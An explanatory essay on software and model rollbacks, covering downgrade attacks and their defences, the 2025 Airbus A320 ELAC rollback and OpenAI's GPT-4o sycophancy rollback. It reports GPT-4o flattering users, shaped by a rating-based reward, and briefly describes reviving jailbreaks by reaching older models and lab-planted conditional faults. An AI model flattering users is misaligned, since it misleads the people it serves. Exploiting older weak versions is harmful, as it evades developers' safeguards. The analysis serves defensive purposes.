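Old software can be dangerous even when it works perfectly. Suppose release 6 of an infusion pump's software accepts commands from anyone on the hospital's network, and release 7 fixes this. An attacker could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker obtains a copy of release 6, perhaps from an old download page.
2. The attacker sends it to a pump running release 7 and presents it as an update.
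3. The pump checks the digital signature. The manufacturer really did sign release 6 and the attacker has not altered it, so the check succeeds.
4. The pump installs release 6, and the attacker uses the flaw to take control.

The same trick can work on stored data. In an example from *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020), Bob withdraws Alice's permission to edit a file, and she regains it by putting back an older permissions record that still has a valid signature.

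The usual defence is a counter that can only rise. Each release has a number, and the pump keeps a record of the highest number it has installed, stored in memory that an attacker can't reset. After installing release 7, it refuses release 6. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes using a security chip to keep such a counter for a database.

A counter does not protect a pump that has missed updates. A pump stored for a year with release 5 installed will accept release 6 as newer, even if later releases have replaced it. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) treats this as a separate attack. To prevent it, the pump needs a way to check which release is current.

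The Update Framework (TUF), a security design for software repositories, supplies that information. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that a repository using TUF publishes signed metadata with the size and hash of each file. The repository also regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest metadata, even when there has been no update, and every statement has an expiry date. If an attacker replays last year's statement, the pump rejects it because it has expired. The pump needs a reliable clock to check the expiry date, and a hospital without a network connection needs another way to get fresh statements.

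The device has to carry out these checks properly. Uptane adapts TUF for cars, whose many small computers may each need different software. According to *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), two groups of researchers considered Uptane vulnerable to rollback attacks because the car did not verify updates well enough during installation.

### Letting the owner back in

The same defences can block a legitimate rollback. A railway company must be able to return to the previous release, but a counter that rises with every update would prevent the train from installing it.

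The manufacturer can solve this by issuing the old program as a new release. If release 7 of the pump's software gives wrong doses, the manufacturer packages the program from release 6 as release 8 and signs it. The pump accepts it because 8 is higher than 7, and an attacker cannot do the same without the manufacturer's signing key. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a more general system for cloud applications. Its counter also only rises, but the record tied to the newest value lists older versions as well as the current one. An authorised person can restore one of those older versions, and the system rejects any outdated record that an attacker supplies.

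The signature on release 8 proves that the manufacturer authorised the return, but the old program is still unsafe because it accepts commands from anyone on the network. The manufacturer should first add the security fix to the old program, which makes the result partly a forward repair, or disconnect the pumps from the network until it can. Another option is a separate security counter that rises only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Operators can then move freely between releases with the same security number.

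Official rules balance protection and recovery differently. NIST's 2018 guidelines on device firmware, SP 800-193, combine protection against unauthorised changes with recovery to a trusted state. UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, requires that a vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted update. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly and then behaves badly.

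The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices is stricter, advising manufacturers not to allow downgrades unless safety requires them. This is compatible with the rollback plan the agency suggests for AI devices if the manufacturer controls the rollback and an outsider cannot trigger it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to deal with vulnerabilities, including through security updates. It also lets them keep public archives of old versions if they warn users about the risks of unsupported software. Such an archive helps people with a legitimate need for an old release, but attackers can also download from it.

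### Old models with known weaknesses

For a language model, the equivalent of the pump's flaw is often a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose people publish a jailbreak for release 2 and the developer trains release 3 to resist it. If the developer later restores release 2, the published prompt will work again, and anyone can find it with a web search.

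The developer can keep the newer safety filters in front of the older weights, but will have to test the combination. It should also add every new jailbreak to the regression tests for each version it might restore, so that it knows before an emergency how exposed that version is. The older version can sometimes be more secure than the newer one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which an update makes a model lose its resistance to attack on particular inputs.

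Attackers may be able to reach an older model without breaking in. If a provider still offers release 2 as a dated snapshot, an attacker can request it by name. A system that sends difficult questions to an old model, as Sheng and Lu propose, might create a less obvious route, because an attacker could try to write questions that trigger the switch. Providers can close the first route by withdrawing the snapshot, but customers who rely on it can then no longer roll back to it.

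Counters and expiry dates can protect a model inside a pump or a car, where the manufacturer controls what the device loads, but they have no effect on copies of open weights.

### What a signature on a model proves

To sign a model, a developer calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are complete and unaltered. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

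Signing protects a rollback if an attacker has replaced the archived copy of release 2 with weights that contain a hidden fault, because the signature check will fail before anyone loads them. It also helps people who get open weights from an unofficial site.

A valid signature does not show how a model behaves. If release 3 learned to give unsafe advice from its training data, the developer's signature on it is still genuine. The signature also remains valid after the developer withdraws the release, as it did for the old pump software. The developer could solve that problem by publishing a signed list of approved and withdrawn releases and giving the list an expiry date, as TUF does for software. A hospital's system could then refuse release 3 and still accept the older release 2.

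A model's signature does not cover most models derived from it, because their files differ from the original's. Whoever makes a derived model has to sign it themselves, and their signature identifies them but does not prove which model they started from.

Customers of hosted models cannot check a signature on the weights, because they receive only the model's outputs. They have to trust what the provider says about which version is running, or look for changes in the answers and token probabilities.

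## Rollbacks and withdrawals that were carried out

Over one weekend in November 2025, airlines around the world returned thousands of Airbus A320s to an earlier version of their flight-control software. They installed approved parts under a legally binding order, and the manufacturer and regulators published most of the documents. This makes the A320 rollback the best example of how aviation software rules work when a release fails. The process was very different from OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o seven months earlier.

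### What the A320 update was meant to improve

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, called ELACs. They turn the pilots' sidestick inputs into movements of the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, and the ailerons, which bank the aircraft. In normal operation they also enforce limits, so a pilot who pulls the stick fully back cannot raise the nose far enough to stall the wings.

After some failures, the aircraft loses these protections and its computers switch to a simpler mode called alternate law. In that mode, older A320s had no limit on how far a pilot could raise the nose, so Airbus developed a new software standard, L104, to provide one. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes two maximum angles, one for a pilot who keeps pulling back and one for a pilot who leaves the stick in neutral. Both vary with altitude and apply only in clean configuration,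 for instance with the flaps retracted. The limits delay a stall but don't make it impossible.

L104 also let the aircraft keep its normal protections after both yaw dampers failed, though the protections might work less well. Yaw dampers steady the aircraft against swinging from side to side, and losing both used to remove those protections. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists further improvements, including detection of abnormally low speed at lift-off and a change to prevent the loss of both ailerons during take-off.

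L104 was optional software that Airbus supplied free of charge, under a programme that offers airlines safety improvements beyond the legal requirements. Installing it was the careful choice. Loss of control in flight is one of three kinds of accident that together made up 68 per cent of fatal airline accidents over 20 years, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026).

### How the fault came to light

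On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. BEA thought the drop had probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records.

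Investigators sent the two computers to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination. On 28 November, Airbus alerted airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that computers with ELAC B hardware were vulnerable to solar flares when they ran the L104 software. The same hardware was not vulnerable with earlier software, and the newer ELAC E hardware was not vulnerable with any software. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

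Sources differ on how firmly this explains flight 1230. The NTSB calls the software's design a "possible contributing factor" and says the investigation is continuing. EASA was more definite in a later notice, saying that a software update had introduced a susceptibility that appeared on the JetBlue flight. Thales maintained that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that the software was not its responsibility, according to the Greek news report *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* from Reporter.gr.

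The authorities ordered the return to the previous standard while the argument was still going on. Airbus had told them that L104 could fail dangerously and that the previous standard did not share the weakness, which was what they needed to know. Google's engineers similarly roll back before they fully understand a fault, but they can do it on suspicion within minutes, whereas the authorities' order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight.

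### Going back to L103+

EASA issued its emergency directive on the same day as Airbus's alert. EASA's *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) defined L104 as the affected standard and L103+ as the serviceable one. Airlines had to switch from L104 to L103+ before an aircraft's next flight. The only exception was that an aircraft away from a maintenance base could make up to three flights without passengers to reach one. The FAA issued a matching order that day.

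On an aircraft that could load data into its ELACs, the mechanics then read the part numbers of both computers, uploaded L103+ to the first, checked that it now reported the right part number, and did the same for the second. The field-loading rules call for this check after loading.

On other aircraft, mechanics had to replace both ELACs with units that already contained L103+, either because the installed ELACs could not accept new software on board or because the aircraft lacked the means to load it. Each replacement was an ELAC B with older software rather than a redesigned part, though press reports called this a hardware fix. It was difficult to find enough replacements. Airbus referred airlines to Thales for spares, and its instructions mention computers on loan. ch-aviation (2025) understood that the aircraft needing replacement units were older ones.

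Airbus also had to waive some restrictions in its parts catalogue, which specifies which units may replace which others on an aircraft. The entries for the ELAC would not be correct until Airbus amended them a week later, so it told airlines to disregard the affected restrictions in the meantime. Such restrictions have much the same effect as the counter that stops a device from accepting an older release, and someone with the authority to set them aside had to do so.

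Airbus estimated that the work would take three hours of labour for each aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the cost of that labour at $255 an aircraft, or $140,250 for the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need it. The agency had no reliable figure for parts, and its estimate leaves out cancelled flights, which probably cost some airlines far more than the labour.

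### Finding the right aircraft

Airbus (2025) put the number of potentially affected aircraft at around 6,000. Airlines had to work out which of their own aircraft were affected, and the results varied considerably from airline to airline.

| Fleet | Aircraft of the A320 family | Aircraft affected |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | 485 | 209, after a first count of about 340 |
| IndiGo | 364 | about 200 |
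| Turkish Airlines | 177 | 8 |
| All US-registered aircraft | 2,007 | about 550 |

The last row comes from the FAA and the others from ch-aviation. American's number fell because Airbus clarified which aircraft it meant. Every A320neo with L104 on ELAC B was on Airbus's list, but an older A320 with L104 was included only if it also had upturned wingtips, called sharklets, or a particular setting of the function that reduces loads on the wing. Airbus issued three versions of the alert in two days, and EASA later explained that the revisions clarified the affected configurations.

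An airline with poor records would have had to inspect every aircraft or ground them all. In practice, most airlines finished quickly. By the morning of 29 November, IndiGo had done nearly all its aircraft and Wizz Air had finished. AirAsia had planned for 48 hours but finished in 24, according to The Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive* (2025). Avianca expected so much disruption that it stopped selling tickets until 8 December. On 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

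Verification took very little of that time. The mechanics verified that each computer contained L103+, and the airlines reported the result to Airbus within a week. Airbus did not instruct anyone to verify L103+ itself again. It was an established standard, the rest of the aircraft had been designed to work with it, and the rules let an airline rely on the original approval.

### What the airlines gave up

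Going back to L103+ almost certainly removed the new protections, although no regulator or manufacturer seems to have announced this. Airbus had introduced the limit on nose-up angle with L104, so an aircraft returned to the earlier standard should have lost it, along with the other improvements in that release. Changes to the pilots' documents also suggest that the protections were lost. Airbus undertook to amend these documents to match the restored software, and EASA later made changes to the flight manual compulsory.

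Airbus's publications from early 2026 are harder to reconcile. The safety brochure still lists the nose-up limit as available to A320 operators and puts the share of the fleet that has it at 20 per cent. But L104 is missing from the table of contents of Airbus's *Digest of available enhancements* (2026), although it had its own page in the previous edition. The 20 per cent may be older A320s outside the affected configurations, which could keep L104, and perhaps aircraft with ELAC E hardware. The brochure gives no figure for the fleet before the rollback, so it doesn't show how many aircraft lost the limit.

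The rollback was still a sensible trade. The protections in L104 matter when something else has already failed and the pilot then makes a mistake, while the fault could affect a healthy aircraft in level flight, with the autopilot on and passengers out of their seats. But for an airline that had installed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control, rolling back increased that risk again.

### From rollback to forward repair

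EASA's November directive defined L103+ as the only serviceable standard, which had the side effect of excluding even a corrected successor to L104. An emergency order has to be simple, and naming one known good version is about as simple as it can be, but this also rules out later versions that fix the fault.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which took effect on 22 July 2026, removed the limit on later ELAC versions. It allows L103+ "or any subsequent ELAC" that Airbus approves for the aircraft and that is not one of the affected units, but does not name a particular successor. The directive kept the ban on reinstalling L104 in the affected aircraft and gave airlines seven days to update their flight manuals. It also referred them to directives from 2018 and 2022 with further requirements on which ELACs they may install, so an airline that had problems with L103+ could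 not simply switch to an older version.

The rollback was a temporary measure that made the fleet safe to fly within days and gave the regulator and the manufacturer some months to settle what could replace L103+. The lost protections can return only in a later release, which will need the full verification that the rollback avoided.

### GPT-4o's rollback, removal and return

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was also intended to improve the product. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

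The tests before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had remarked that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests that decided a release specifically measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the evaluation and trial results. It gave the testers' warning too little weight, whereas nobody is known to have had a warning before the A320 pitched down.

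OpenAI's interim change to the system prompt let the company reduce the harm at once, for every user, while it prepared the full rollback. Airlines had no such interim fix for the A320 and could only keep the aircraft on the ground.

It is less clear what OpenAI verified. The version it restored had already served millions of people, which is good evidence that nothing drastic was wrong with it. That version had provoked far fewer complaints, but it may still have been sycophantic. Airbus could identify a mechanism that was absent from L103+, whereas sycophancy is a matter of degree, and OpenAI was returning to a level it considered acceptable.

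OpenAI's two public accounts of the episode dealt mainly with what it would do differently. In the first, published within days, the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it discussed its testing and made several commitments meant to catch future faults sooner. It said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when other measures looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, test for sycophancy, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

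In August 2025 OpenAI reversed another decision about GPT-4o. It had removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. GPT-5 stayed in service, so this was not a rollback but the reversal of a withdrawal, and the withdrawn model had been working as intended. OpenAI could restore it easily because it still had the weights and the machines to run them. Users had no way to restore the model themselves, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

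### Comparing the two rollbacks

OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version, and most airlines took not much longer, although mechanics had to visit every aircraft. The faults differed more in how long they took to notice. GPT-4o's users reported the flattery almost immediately, because they were having hundreds of millions of conversations with the model. Airlines had been able to install L104 since at least early 2024, but the directives cite only one event, in October 2025. A fault that appears only under rare conditions can spread through most of a fleet before anyone has a reason to reverse the update. The conditional faults that Dubiński and colleagues produced in AI models in the laboratory would also be slow to notice, and a fast rollback procedure would not reveal them.

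The airlines also had better proof than ChatGPT's users of which version had been restored. A mechanic can read the part number from each computer, and it is illegal to reinstall L104 in an affected aircraft. ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI's statement, because the model name on the screen stayed the same throughout.

Neither rollback undid harm that had already occurred. The rollbacks could not help the 22 people hurt on flight 1230 before L103+ was restored, or anyone who had stopped taking a medicine with encouragement from the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

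These cases cannot show how often rollbacks succeed. They are known because the fault was conspicuous and the companies had to explain themselves in public. A provider that quietly restores last week's model after a bad update may never mention it, and a rollback that fails for lack of a usable old version is likely to be recorded as something else, such as an outage or a hurried correction. In both cases described here, someone had kept the previous release, and one company or regulator could get it to everyone concerned, so they provide little evidence about open-weight models or products whose first release is faulty.

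Even the A320 rollback has not been shown experimentally to work. One known event in so many flights is too few to estimate a rate, so a year without another event under L103+ would be little evidence that it is safer than L104. The case for the rollback rests on Airbus's engineering analysis of why the older software is not vulnerable. That is a respectable basis, but developers who restore an older AI model seldom have a comparable analysis.
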